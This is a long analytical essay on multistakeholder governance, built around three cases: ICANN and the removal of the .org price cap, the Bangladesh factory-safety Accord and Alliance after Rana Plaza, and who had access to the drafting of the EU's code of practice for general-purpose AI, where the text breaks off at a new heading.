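In a multistakeholder body, companies, civil society and often governments share decisions as separate groups. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is probably the best-known example. Almost anyone can attend its meetings, comment on its plans or join many of its working groups, whereas the British government chooses the nine members of the Low Pay Commission.

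ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California that controls the top level of the internet's naming system. It decides which endings, such as .org and .info, web addresses can have, and for each ending it contracts with one operator, called a registry. The registry sells names wholesale to registrars, which sell them to the public. A charity that wants an address ending in .org might buy it from the registrar Namecheap, which pays the Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit that runs .org. If the charity dislikes Namecheap's prices, it can switch to another registrar, but it can't avoid PIR's wholesale price without changing its address, which may be on every leaflet it has printed.

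The insiders in a registry contract are ICANN and the registry, and the outsiders include everyone who owns a domain name. Nearly all of ICANN's income comes from fees that registries and registrars pay. Those fees mostly depend on the number of names sold, so ICANN doesn't gain directly when a registry raises its prices.

### How the groups and the board decide

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. According to BTW Media, a nominating committee picks eight of them. Three "supporting organisations", which deal with network addresses, country endings such as .uk and generic endings such as .org, pick two each. The organisations that represent individual users, known together as At-Large, pick one, and ICANN's president has the last seat. Under the bylaws, every director must serve ICANN's interests as she sees them and can't take instructions from the group that picked her, so the users'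 organisations can't tell their one director how to vote.

Policy for generic domain endings starts in a working group, often open to anyone. The draft then goes to a council with two houses, one for registries and registrars and the other for business users, internet providers and non-commercial groups. A policy gets the council's strongest backing if it wins two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. Under this form of chamber voting, registries and registrars can deny a policy that backing. The board can reject a policy with the strongest backing only by a vote of more than two-thirds.

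Users' representatives can join the working groups, but At-Large has only a non-voting liaison on the council. It also appoints five of the 15 voting members of the nominating committee, and its advisory committee can advise the board on anything that affects users. The governments' advisory committee has more influence. The board needs 60 percent of its votes to reject advice that the governments have agreed on by consensus, and must then look for a compromise with them, while users' advice has no comparable protection.

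This process can't set wholesale prices, because the registry contracts exclude prices from the policies it can impose. ICANN's staff negotiate prices privately with each registry. So the working groups and the two houses never vote on prices, the issue on which registries and their customers are most likely to disagree.

### The election of 2000

Users once had a better claim on the board. When ICANN began in 1998, it planned to let them elect nine of its 19 directors. It later cut this to five for the first election, in 2000, and four of the unelected founding directors stayed on. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could join the electorate free. About 158,000 people signed up, about 76,000 activated their membership with a code that came by post, and 34,035 voted online. Each region elected one director:

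| Region | Votes cast |
|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 |
| Europe | 11,309 |
| North America | 3,449 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 |
| Africa | 130 |

About 45 percent of activated members voted, but they made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's internet users. A vote in Africa counted for about 137 times as much as one in Asia. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' club, and North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer who had long criticised ICANN, but the winner in Asia worked for Fujitsu.

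Auerbach asked to see ICANN's corporate records, but its management wanted him to accept conditions first. He sued under a California law that lets directors inspect records, and won in 2002. By then the board was already getting rid of the elections. The board's defenders worried about cost and fraud, and about companies or governments enrolling people in bulk. A committee under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, had suggested a compromise that let only domain name owners vote, since ICANN could check who they were. The board chose to end user elections, and the five elected directors couldn't outvote the other fourteen. Users got an advisory committee instead, and didn't get a voting seat on the board until 2010.

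The worry about bulk enrolment was reasonable, particularly when 66 votes were enough for a majority in Africa. Low turnout is a weaker objection, since 34,035 people is far more than choose any ICANN director now. An outsider seat is also insecure if insiders can abolish it by majority vote.

### The powers of 2016

Until 2016, ICANN also answered to the US government through a contract to manage the root of the naming system. The contract expired at the end of that September, after a Texas judge rejected a last-minute challenge from four state attorneys general, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*. ICANN needed another check on its board, so it created the Empowered Community, which consists of the three supporting organisations and the two advisory committees of governments and users.

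The Empowered Community formally appoints 15 of the directors and can remove any of them. It can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws, and the board needs its approval to change the most important bylaws. It can also inspect records and start an independent review of whether ICANN has broken its own rules. ICANN's groups had considered making the Community the corporation's sole legal member but decided against it because, as BTW Media explains, California law would have given a member powers that ICANN couldn't fully limit.

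Users are one of five groups in the Empowered Community, a much bigger share than their one seat in 16 on the board. But they can't do much alone. Removing the whole board, for example, takes the support of four groups. The Empowered Community routinely appoints directors and has approved changes to the protected bylaws, but it appears never to have removed a director against the board's wishes or rejected a budget. That could mean the threat of using these powers restrains the board, or that four groups with different interests rarely agree to oppose it. The community has no power to reject a registry contract.

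### Lifting the .org price cap

Under its 2013 contract, PIR could charge registrars at most $8.25 a year for each .org name, a maximum that rose by 10 percent a year from 2014. In March 2019 ICANN proposed a new ten-year contract with no maximum. The contract would require six months' notice of most increases in renewal prices, and customers could renew at the old price for up to ten years before an increase took effect. This helps a charity that can pay ten years' fees in advance, but it doesn't limit the price after that.

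*Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth, 2022), written by the three arbitrators who later heard a complaint about the decision, reconstructs what happened. ICANN's staff had been negotiating since May 2018, mostly by telephone. They briefed the board at a January 2019 workshop for which there are no minutes, and the board didn't intervene.

ICANN then opened the proposal to public comment and received more than 3,200 submissions about .org, according to BTW Media, compared with one at the previous renewal in 2013. Almost all the commenters opposed removing the cap. Most of the submissions seem to have come from an online template by the Internet Commerce Association, which represents people who invest in domain names. An investor with thousands of names has far more to gain from cheap renewals than a charity with one. Ayres and Braithwaite would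 probably not have minded, since they expected private interests to provide much of the opposition to cosy deals.

Other comments took more effort to write. National Public Radio, the YMCA and other non-profits said in a joint letter that they relied on predictable fees, and called the change "conformity for its own sake". An association representing trade-association executives answered ICANN's main argument, that .org should have the same contract as the 1,200 or so endings created since 2012. It said that some operators of those newer endings had paid millions of dollars for them, while PIR was a contractor looking after an ending that already existed.

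ICANN's staff summarised these objections in fair detail on 3 June. They then justified removing the cap in almost the same words they had published before anybody commented. The panel printed the two passages side by side. ICANN signed the new contract on 30 June, after another board workshop without minutes.

Comments had made a difference in 2006, when ICANN first considered removing the price cap. After more than 2,000 comments from over 1,000 people, the board told its staff to renegotiate, and the cap stayed. In 2019, however, the board left the matter to staff. By then there were also many more domain endings to choose from, which made it easier to argue that competition would hold prices down, and ICANN's contract with the US government had ended. Any of these differences might explain why the second campaign failed.

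The argument from competition had a gap. In 2009 ICANN's economist, Dennis Carlton, had advised that the new endings didn't need price caps. He also pointed out that caps on the old endings would restrain prices for the new ones, because customers could buy an old name at a capped price instead. ICANN was now citing the uncapped contracts for new endings as a reason to remove the caps on old ones. ICANN did not publicly explain whether Carlton's reasoning still held without those caps.

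### An independent panel without the power to order

Namecheap asked ICANN's board to reconsider. The board refused, and Namecheap started an independent review in February 2020. ICANN replied that the company had no standing because the change hadn't yet harmed it. The panel disagreed because Namecheap bought names from the registries, which gave it a concrete interest in a fair procedure, and because the ten-year contracts already exposed it to a risk of higher prices.

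In December 2022 a panel of Hendrix and colleagues ruled that ICANN had broken its articles and bylaws in three ways over the .org and .info contracts. ICANN hadn't acted openly and transparently. Removing the price caps was a policy decision for the board, but the board had never formally made it. ICANN also hadn't followed the procedure meant to ensure that it served the global public interest. The panel rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination, said it didn't question ICANN's good faith, and left open whether prices needed a cap.

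It thought the case for a cap was much stronger for .org than for .info. PIR had introduced .ngo in 2014 as an alternative for charities, but it had attracted only about 4,000 registrations, while .org had over 10 million. Even the chair of ICANN's board, Maarten Botterman, testified that non-profits got something extra from .org. He said his children's school in Belgium had treated .org sites as trustworthy.

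The panel also had trouble finding out why ICANN had acted. ICANN claimed legal privilege for almost all its internal documents, which left practically no record of its deliberations. Outsiders could not see how the staff had assessed the published comments.

The main weakness was the remedy, because the panel could declare that ICANN had broken its rules but could only recommend what to do about it. One clause of the bylaws binds ICANN to a panel's decisions, but another lets the board "affirm or reject compliance", and the panel decided that the second, more specific clause prevailed. It recommended that the board make the decision itself, after an open process that involved a range of stakeholders, and consider hiring an economist. If the board then found that caps served the public interest, ICANN should try to amend the contracts, which would have needed PIR's signature.

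The Empowered Community might have got further than Namecheap. When the Community brings a case, ICANN pays for its lawyers and experts, and if the Community wins, the board must comply within 30 days. The panel would still have to decide what it could order. Namecheap had to pay its own lawyers and experts for nearly three years of proceedings, which few charities would do over a $10 domain name. ICANN had to pay the panel's fees and administrative costs, which were about $856,000.

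The board hired an economist, Gregory Leonard, who concluded that neither .org nor .info had "substantial and durable market power", according to a paper prepared for the board's meeting of 10 November 2024 (ICANN, 2024). His main evidence was that in four years without caps, PIR hadn't raised its price and the price of .info hadn't gone up by more than the old cap would have allowed. Namecheap replied that he hadn't properly analysed which other endings customers would accept, and that the registries were probably waiting for the dispute to end before raising prices. Leonard answered in a second report that none of this changed his view.

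The board then resolved to keep both contracts uncapped. Its proposed reasons mention Leonard's reports, Namecheap's reply and the comments from 2019, but no new round of public comment. Commenters finally got a formal decision with reasons five years after the signing, but it didn't change the outcome.

Meanwhile, Namecheap had gone to court in California. In February 2025 the court confirmed the panel's ruling as a judgment, and in April Namecheap asked it to make ICANN approach the registries about price controls. The court refused at the end of July. *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* (Murphy, 2025) quotes the order, in which the judge reasoned that ICANN had considered the panel's recommendations and hadn't rejected any of its findings, so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". Namecheap had also started a second independent review, but dropped it that November.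 Petillion's letter for the company, *Namecheap, Inc. v. ICANN, ICDR Case No. 01-24-0007-7322* (2025), kept open the possibility of a third.

A duty to consider advice is easy to satisfy because it requires only proof that someone considered the advice. Utility commissions can't dismiss a consumer advocate's evidence as easily, because a court can overturn their orders.

### The sale that ICANN blocked

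Less than five months after PIR got its uncapped contract, its non-profit parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Many charities suspected that Ethos was paying partly for the freedom to raise prices. PIR had more than 10 million domain names, so each extra dollar on the annual price would bring in more than $10 million a year if customers stayed.

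The sale needed ICANN's consent. Charities and digital-rights groups campaigned against it, and Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10 percent a year for several years. In its first review case, Namecheap asked for an emergency order to stop the change of control, but the emergency panelist refused in March 2020. ICANN questioned PIR about the deal and put off its decision more than once.

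California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, asked ICANN for documents in January and wrote again on 15 April to urge it to reject the deal. ICANN postponed its decision again, and on 30 April its board withheld consent. The board objected that PIR would owe its loyalty to investors instead of non-profits, and that the deal would leave PIR with $360 million of debt.

Some of the credit for the refusal belongs to ICANN's process. The delays gave opponents time to organise, and the board gave largely the same reasons as they had. But Becerra supervised charitable corporations in California, including ICANN, and could take them to court. The refusal came two weeks after his letter. A year earlier, when no official was threatening to act, the board had let staff override almost unanimous opposition. Becerra probably influenced the decision more than the public campaign did, although the campaign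 may be why he took an interest.

The two decisions also differed in what would happen if ICANN did nothing. The sale couldn't go ahead without its consent, so the board could protect customers just by withholding it, but once the price cap had gone, ICANN could restore it only with the registry's agreement. The board might therefore have refused the sale even without Becerra's letter.

Prices since then suggest that the refusal mattered. By August 2025, according to Murphy, PIR hadn't raised the price of .org since the cap ended. Identity Digital, the for-profit company that runs .info, had raised its price every year, from $10.84 to $19, an increase of 75 percent, or nearly 10 percent a year. A 10 percent limit on increases to the actual price would have allowed about $19.20. The old formula was looser because it raised the permitted maximum each year whether or not the registry had charged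 it. So neither price is yet clearly higher than the cap would have allowed.

But the wholesale price of a .org address has not changed for six years, probably because a non-profit still sets it. Leonard gave PIR's non-profit status as a reason not to expect excessive increases. His advice to leave .org uncapped therefore relied partly on the board's decision four years earlier to block PIR's sale. PIR also had a reason to keep prices down while Namecheap's cases continued, so prices after 2025 will be better evidence of whether non-profit status restrains them.

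### Who speaks and who gets listened to

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Center tried to find out whether public comments usually fail to influence ICANN's board by comparing about 100,000 postings to ICANN's early online forums with the board's decisions. John Palfrey, who led the work, concluded in *The End of the Experiment* (2004) that ICANN had not attracted and used enough public involvement to serve as the semi-democratic body it was meant to be.

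The number of postings exaggerates the number of people, since a few enthusiasts can fill a forum. The board may have had other reasons for a decision that matched most of the postings, and it may have conceded something to a good argument even when it decided against most of them. The data also come from ICANN's first few years, before it had the Empowered Community or its current rules on comments. The study is better evidence that the forums were a poor way to influence the board than that users had no influence at all.

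For *Inequality and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2022), Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte surveyed several hundred participants in ICANN about who had influence there and whether they had confidence in the institution. Many saw large inequalities, for example between people from rich and poor countries or between native English speakers and others, and thought them a problem. Yet seeing such inequalities was only weakly associated with lower confidence in ICANN.

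The survey covered people who were still involved, which limits how much reassurance ICANN can take from the result. It would have missed someone who gave up after two meetings because she couldn't follow the jargon or afford the flights. People who have spent years on working groups may also be reluctant to conclude that ICANN isn't worth their time.

*Hegemonic practices in multistakeholder Internet governance* (2023), by Aaron van Klyton and co-authors, analyses transcripts of ICANN meetings and describes three habits that help to keep power with those who already hold it. Speakers promoted participation as a good thing in itself, which the paper calls "participatory evangelism". They also kept contentious matters out of the open discussion and praised the existing arrangements. This fits the price-cap case, where the open part of the process was busy while staff and the registries settled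 the terms by telephone.

Transcripts, however, leave out the emails and corridor conversations in which people may strike deals. Deciding that a remark is "evangelism" and not sincere thanks also takes judgement, and researchers who expect to find domination might hear it in ordinary politeness. The study can show how people at ICANN talk about power, but not that talking differently would have changed a contract.

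All three studies leave out most of the people whom ICANN affects. More than 10 million .org names were in use in 2019. Even if each of the 3,200 submissions had come from a different owner, only about one owner in 3,000 would have commented. Most owners probably never heard of the proposal, and those who did had little reason to learn how ICANN works when only a few dollars were at stake.

### What openness may protect

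When critics complain that ICANN ignored 3,200 people, its defenders can reasonably reply that it never promised them a vote. If the number of comments decided the outcome, anyone with a good template and a mailing list could rewrite a contract, and in 2019 the domain investors would have done so. BTW Media argues that fifty well-supported objections would have created the same duty to respond, and that even ten thousand form letters wouldn't have amounted to a veto. The panel's findings fit this view, since they concerned ICANN's failure to give reasons and the lack of a board decision, and would have been much the same with fewer comments.

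This justifies ICANN's right to disagree with commenters, but not what its staff did. If a comment is only evidence, somebody should at least weigh it and explain the result. Getting that explanation took five years and a proceeding similar to a lawsuit.

A broader defence of openness is that it keeps the naming system out of governments' hands. Some governments, including Russia's and China's, have wanted to give the United Nations or its telecommunications agency a bigger role in running the internet. When the US government announced in 2014 that it would give up its own role, it said it wouldn't accept a replacement run by governments. That ruled out an ordinary treaty body but allowed an organisation in which engineers, companies and civil society took part in decisions. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying its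 role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. A body in which governments voted might have had trouble staying out of the dispute.

It is hard to tell how much of this independence comes from openness. ICANN is also legally based in California and has long had support from US administrations of both parties, as well as from engineers who could obstruct any successor they distrusted. A closed technical body with the same support might have resisted governments just as well. Users might still prefer ICANN to a treaty body, where they would probably have had no director at all. That is a reason to keep ICANN, but it does not show that ICANN responds to users' views.

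Government can also protect users. The strongest protection for .org's customers came from Becerra, a state official with no seat at ICANN, who could act because ICANN was subject to California law. Some people have proposed making ICANN an international organisation with legal immunity to free it from American control. If that had happened, Becerra might have had no way to threaten it.

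## Voluntary standards bodies and the Bangladesh safety agreement

ICANN controls something registries need, but most multistakeholder bodies have no such power over companies. A chocolate maker or palm oil trader joins one by choice, often after campaigners have embarrassed it, and can leave.

In a typical standards body, companies and civil society groups share a board and agree on a standard, for example that member plantations won't employ children. Auditors then visit members to check that they meet it. Members that pass may print a label on their products, and the board may be able to suspend or expel those that fail and don't fix the problems.

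*The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, catalogued 45 bodies that set such standards across borders. MSI Integrity is a non-profit that studies multistakeholder initiatives (MSIs). Of the 45 bodies, 41 checked whether members complied, nearly always through outside auditors. Only 15 published the results, and 10 could not punish a member that broke the rules.

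### Who sits on the boards

For its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, MSI Integrity (2020) reviewed 40 bodies with more than 10,000 corporate members between them. Only 13 percent included affected people, such as plantation workers or villagers living near a mine, in their governing bodies, and none gave them a majority. Charities and campaign groups usually represent them instead. These groups may know a lot about plantations, but the workers didn't choose them and can't replace them.

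MSI Integrity found that almost a third of the bodies had no complaints procedure for workers or communities. Of the 27 that had one, only seven disclosed what happened to particular complaints, and only six offered complainants any help, such as an advocate. Only 40 percent of the bodies in the 2017 database had a complaints procedure, so either practice improved quickly or the two counts used different definitions.

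The database also records how many seats each group held. In 17 of the 43 bodies with usable figures (40 percent), one group outnumbered every other by at least two to one, and that group wasn't always industry. Civil society was the largest group in 18 bodies and industry in 16. But the most lopsided boards all favoured industry. In three bodies, covering toys, timber and palm oil, industry had at least four times as many seats as any other group, and none of the three had chamber voting or a similar rule to balance the groups.

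### Consensus and delay

Even having half the seats may not help outsiders change a standard. Campaigners are usually the ones who want it changed, and many bodies require a majority or consensus that they can't reach without companies' support. Suppose a board of five companies and five charities considers banning a pesticide that makes plantation workers ill. Under consensus, one company can stop the ban. If each of the ten members independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the ban would pass only about 35 percent of the time.

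If the founding text had included the ban, consensus would also make it hard to remove, as any high voting threshold would. Outsiders therefore have good reason to bargain hard before a body exists, while companies still need their signatures.

Slow procedure also favours the side that prefers the status quo. Suppose the pesticide ban would cost a company $50,000 a month, and each month of working groups costs every participant $3,000 in travel and staff time. The company gains $47,000 from each month's delay. A charity with $30,000 to spend on the issue has to give up after ten months, although nobody has voted against its proposal.

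MSI Integrity reports that groups from poorer countries often lack the money and technical staff to take part effectively, and that civil society groups also put a lot of effort into agreeing on a shared position. Some have left bodies partly because of the resources that taking part required. Leaving can put pressure on companies that joined for the credibility a charity's presence gave them, but it won't do much if a less demanding charity takes the seat.

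### Whether to give up on them

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* concludes that these bodies have failed to protect people from corporate abuse. It argues that they can build trust and start conversations but can't replace public regulation. One of its examples is tea that carried Fairtrade and Rainforest Alliance certification although workers earned as little as 14 cents a day.

Freeman (2020), in *Rethinking MSIs*, replied that it was too soon to give up on multistakeholder initiatives. He had worked for two decades with four prominent ones, including the Fair Labor Association and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which covers security guards at mines and oil fields. He wrote that they aimed to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act. He wanted them to become more transparent and bring in more groups and companies from poorer countries.

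Freeman knows these bodies well, but he also has a stake in their reputation. His claim that all four have highly developed accountability mechanisms is hard to reconcile with the 2017 database's finding that the Voluntary Principles relied on members' own reports.

Both sides want more public regulation, so they disagree less than they seem to. MSI Integrity's evidence is stronger on how the bodies work than on what they achieve. Only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years, so nobody can say with much confidence whether a tea picker would be worse off without them. After two decades, the bodies should be able to produce better evidence.

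### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. A bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in under pressure. The building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Shortly before the collapse, auditors had checked two of its factories against a standard that clothing buyers used.

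Western clothing companies responded with two agreements, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compares them using factory visits, documents and 69 interviews.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, all but one North American |
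| Governing body | Three company and three union seats, with an ILO chair | Four company seats, outside experts, an independent chair and, until 2015, the head of a Bangladeshi factory owners' association |
| Workers' role | Half the seats | An advisory committee |
| Length of commitment | Five years | At least two years |
| Orders from Bangladesh | Companies maintain their volume for two years | No promise |
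| Disputes | Binding arbitration | No binding arbitration |
| Factories in 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them shared with the Accord |

Both were coordination agreements that got their force from the companies' purchases. A factory owner who refuses to install fire doors can survive losing one customer, but losing 200 at once could ruin him. The threat of this collective loss helped unions that had little power of their own. At the time of the disaster, only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories had a registered union, so few workers could have credibly threatened to strike.

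### What arbitration added to the seats

With three of the six seats, the unions could resist a decision they disliked, but they couldn't make a company keep its promises through those seats alone. The Accord also let them take a company to arbitration and then ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. By contrast, the panel that ruled against ICANN could only recommend a remedy.

In 2016, the two global union federations that signed the Accord, IndustriALL and UNI Global, used this power to bring cases against two brands that, they claimed, hadn't done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both cases ended in settlements, and in January 2018 one of the brands agreed to pay $2.3 million. The brands' names stayed confidential in the proceedings, which spared them most of the bad publicity.

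Ordinary company codes give workers much less. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a case in California against Walmart, one of the Alliance's leading members, over the working conditions its code of conduct promised. Walmart said the code existed to protect its own reputation, so workers had no standing to sue.

The value of arbitration depends on the promises it enforces. A University of Sussex policy brief (2025) criticises the Accord for defining its funding obligations poorly, which led brands and factory owners to argue about who should pay for repairs. The factory owners hadn't signed the Accord, so the unions could hold them to it only through the brands.

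The Alliance's advisory committee had some influence. Nine months after the Alliance began, the committee got it to add a rule against punishing workers who refused to enter a dangerous building. The rule was weaker than the Accord's. It protected a worker only if the danger to her life was serious and imminent, whereas under the Accord she only had to believe that the building was unsafe. A factory that retaliated was also barred from supplying any of the Accord's brands, while the Alliance let each brand decide whether to keep buying from it.

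### Closures and complaints

The Accord and the Alliance had very similar inspections. They agreed on common standards based on Bangladesh's building code and recognised each other's inspections in shared factories. By September 2016 the Accord had cut ties with 41 factories, about 2.5 percent of its total, and the Alliance had suspended 97, about 13 percent. The company-led Alliance was therefore at least as willing to drop suppliers. That doesn't make it the safer body, because workers at a dropped factory can lose their jobs or end up making clothes for another buyer in the same building.

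The Alliance also got money to workers faster when an unsafe factory closed. It paid them up to two months' wages from a fund its members had set up, and often paid part of this within days. It left employers to pay another two months' wages, and it is unclear whether they did.

The Accord promised workers four to six months' pay but required them to negotiate it with the employer, with help from unions and pressure from the brands. At one of eight factories that closed, workers received the full amount. At three others they received two or three months' pay, and the remaining four cases were still open when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote. Even some unionists on the Accord's side preferred the Alliance's speed.

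The Accord had good reason for its approach, because owners who know that a foreign brand will pay can neglect their legal duties. Negotiating also gave weak unions practice and something to show potential members. But negotiations could delay payment, and a migrant worker who has just lost her job needs rent money this week.

The Alliance set up an anonymous complaints helpline, which received nearly 99,000 calls in a little over two years. About a fifth of the issues reported concerned safety. Staff passed complaints to factory managers, and the Alliance's experts stepped in when the danger was serious. The Accord's complaints procedure was far harder to use and had received only 67 complaints by October 2016, but it could result in an order.

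At a Dhaka factory called Dress and Dismatic, managers forced nine workers to resign after union members reported that the building was carrying too much weight. After a six-month investigation, the Accord told the factory to rehire the workers and pay their lost wages or stop supplying the Accord's brands, and the factory complied.

Managers at BEO Apparel, a supplier to the supermarket chain Lidl, sacked 48 workers who had attended a meeting called by the Accord, then refused an order to reinstate them. During the dispute, Accord negotiators saw attackers beat the union's general secretary and other workers with sticks and iron bars. The owner then closed the factory, along with another that he knew the brands would have to drop. The sacked workers eventually received their back pay and severance, but about 1,000 people had lost their jobs at BEO alone.

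### What the comparison can isolate

The two agreements began within months of each other in the same country and industry, and their inspectors used the same building standards, which makes the comparison better than most. But it can't isolate the effect of the union seats, because the Accord also had arbitration, a longer commitment, a promise of orders and many more companies.

The companies also chose which agreement to join. Some American brands stayed out of the Accord because it was legally binding, so the companies that signed may have been more willing to pay for repairs from the start. A new fire escape in a factory shared by both agreements also can't be attributed to just one of them.

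The Accord also influenced the Alliance. Donaghey and Reinecke call this "levelling up" and argue that the Alliance had to match much of what the Accord did or look like a poor imitation. If they are right, the Alliance would have been weaker without the Accord, and comparing the two understates what the Accord achieved. They also point out that Bangladesh's garment factories had had no other major accident by the time they wrote, but that is evidence for both agreements together, and a few years is a short time to judge the risk of rare disasters.

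The unions' seats probably mattered most where the unions themselves acted. Their representatives on the Accord's steering committee raised awkward questions about who would pay for compensation and repairs, and unions took up workers' complaints that might otherwise have gone unaddressed.

Company pressure can also work without union seats on the governing body. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have joint safety committees of managers and workers. In a randomised trial carried out with the Alliance, multinational companies enforced this law on some of their suppliers. According to IGC's *Improving labour standards*, compliance and safety indicators improved, though how much depended on how well organised the factory was.

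Evidence on the Accord's repairs is favourable, but it reflects several causes. Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020), in *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh*, found that the Accord improved safety substantially, particularly compared with the Sustainability Compact, a public agreement between Bangladesh, the European Union and the ILO. Unions and employers supported the Compact too, so worker support alone can't explain the Accord's advantage, and the brands' buying power is a likely reason for it.

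Anner and Bair (2022) conclude in *The Bangladesh Accord and Alliance* that safe workplaces need detailed standards, trained inspectors, penalties, published findings and worker participation. In their view, shared governance and legal consequences make repairs in global supply chains more likely. They treat a union seat as one part of a system, which seems right, but their conclusion doesn't show how much would be lost without that seat.

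### Better conditions and lower wages

Workers may have borne part of the cost of making factories safer. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), a working paper that became a journal article in 2023, used national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries. The mix was chosen because pay and conditions in those industries had followed similar trends before the disaster.

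Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate gain. Women's wages rose by about 20 percent in 2013 relative to the comparison group, but that gain was gone by 2015, and by 2016 their wages were at least 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. By then women also worked about three more hours a week. They seem to have become less likely to have a written contract, though this result is less certain because contracts in the garment industry were already on a different trend. Men's wages showed no clear lasting change.

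Bossavie and colleagues suggest that employers recovered the cost of better conditions from women's pay, partly because women made more use of benefits such as sick leave. Factories paid for most of the repairs, while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices. The Accord required its brands to keep buying from Bangladesh for two years, but it didn't stop them from bargaining over prices.

These estimates reflect everything that changed after Rana Plaza, including a 77 percent rise in the industry's minimum wage in December 2013, so they can't separate the effects of the Accord, the Alliance and the minimum wage. The index of conditions combines sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and everyday dangers such as fumes. It doesn't measure the risk that a building will collapse, so it misses the main benefit both agreements were supposed to bring.

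### The Accord's successors

The Alliance ended in 2018, after five years. Its helpline continued under new management and had taken almost 520,000 calls by January 2026, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*. Women's share of calls rose from about 14 percent at the beginning to as much as 45 percent.

In 2018 more than 190 companies renewed the Accord for three years and agreed to hand its work to a Bangladeshi organisation, now called the RMG Sustainability Council, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Factory owners, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on the council's board. This gave the owners a place that the original Accord had denied them and reduced the unions' share from a half to a third. In 2021 the brands and unions signed a new International Accord, which supports the council's work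 and allows for programmes in other countries.

*300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026) reported that the Accord had 300 signatories by September 2026, the most so far. The Bangladesh programme covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers, and average progress on repairs was 81 percent, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. Hundreds of factories still had hazards to fix. The Bangladesh agreement was due to expire on 31 December 2026, and the parties were preparing to negotiate a renewal.

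A Pakistani programme began in 2023, and brands and unions extended it in early 2026, with automatic renewal to the end of 2029, according to FashionUnited's *Fashion brands reaffirm support for Pakistan Accord for factory safety*. But Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP didn't sign again. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord on Rana Plaza anniversary* reported campaigners' claims that inspectors had found lockable gates, which could trap workers in a fire, at suppliers to both companies. Arbitration can hold a brand to an agreement it has signed, but unions can't force it to renew, so each renewal gives companies another chance to leave or bargain for weaker terms.

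## Who has had a seat in AI rule-making

A company can threaten to walk away from a voluntary agreement while others are still writing it. Developers of large AI models had this advantage in 2024 and 2025, when the European Union drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session, but the code was voluntary and only developers could sign it.

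The code helps to apply the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that refuse must still obey the Act and prove that they do in some other way, which is likely to take more work.

### How the EU wrote its code

People who wanted to take part had to sign up through an online survey by 25 August 2024, and the European Commission admitted those it considered eligible. It admitted nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the drafts. Participants could comment during meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The experts received 354 written submissions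 on the first draft.

Companies that develop the models also had their own workshops with the experts. The European Commission explained that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited.

Everyone else had much less opportunity to contribute. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants sent in questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings they couldn't unmute themselves or post comments, though they could react with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about. The European Commission had promised to share the minutes of the companies' workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's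 sources said it didn't.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesman who denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Other participants did outnumber developers in the main meetings, but they had less access to the experts writing the text.

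The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The lead firm, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI products and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. The campaigners gave no example of a comment that the consultants had distorted, although participants who couldn't see the summaries would have had trouble finding one.

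### What moved between the drafts

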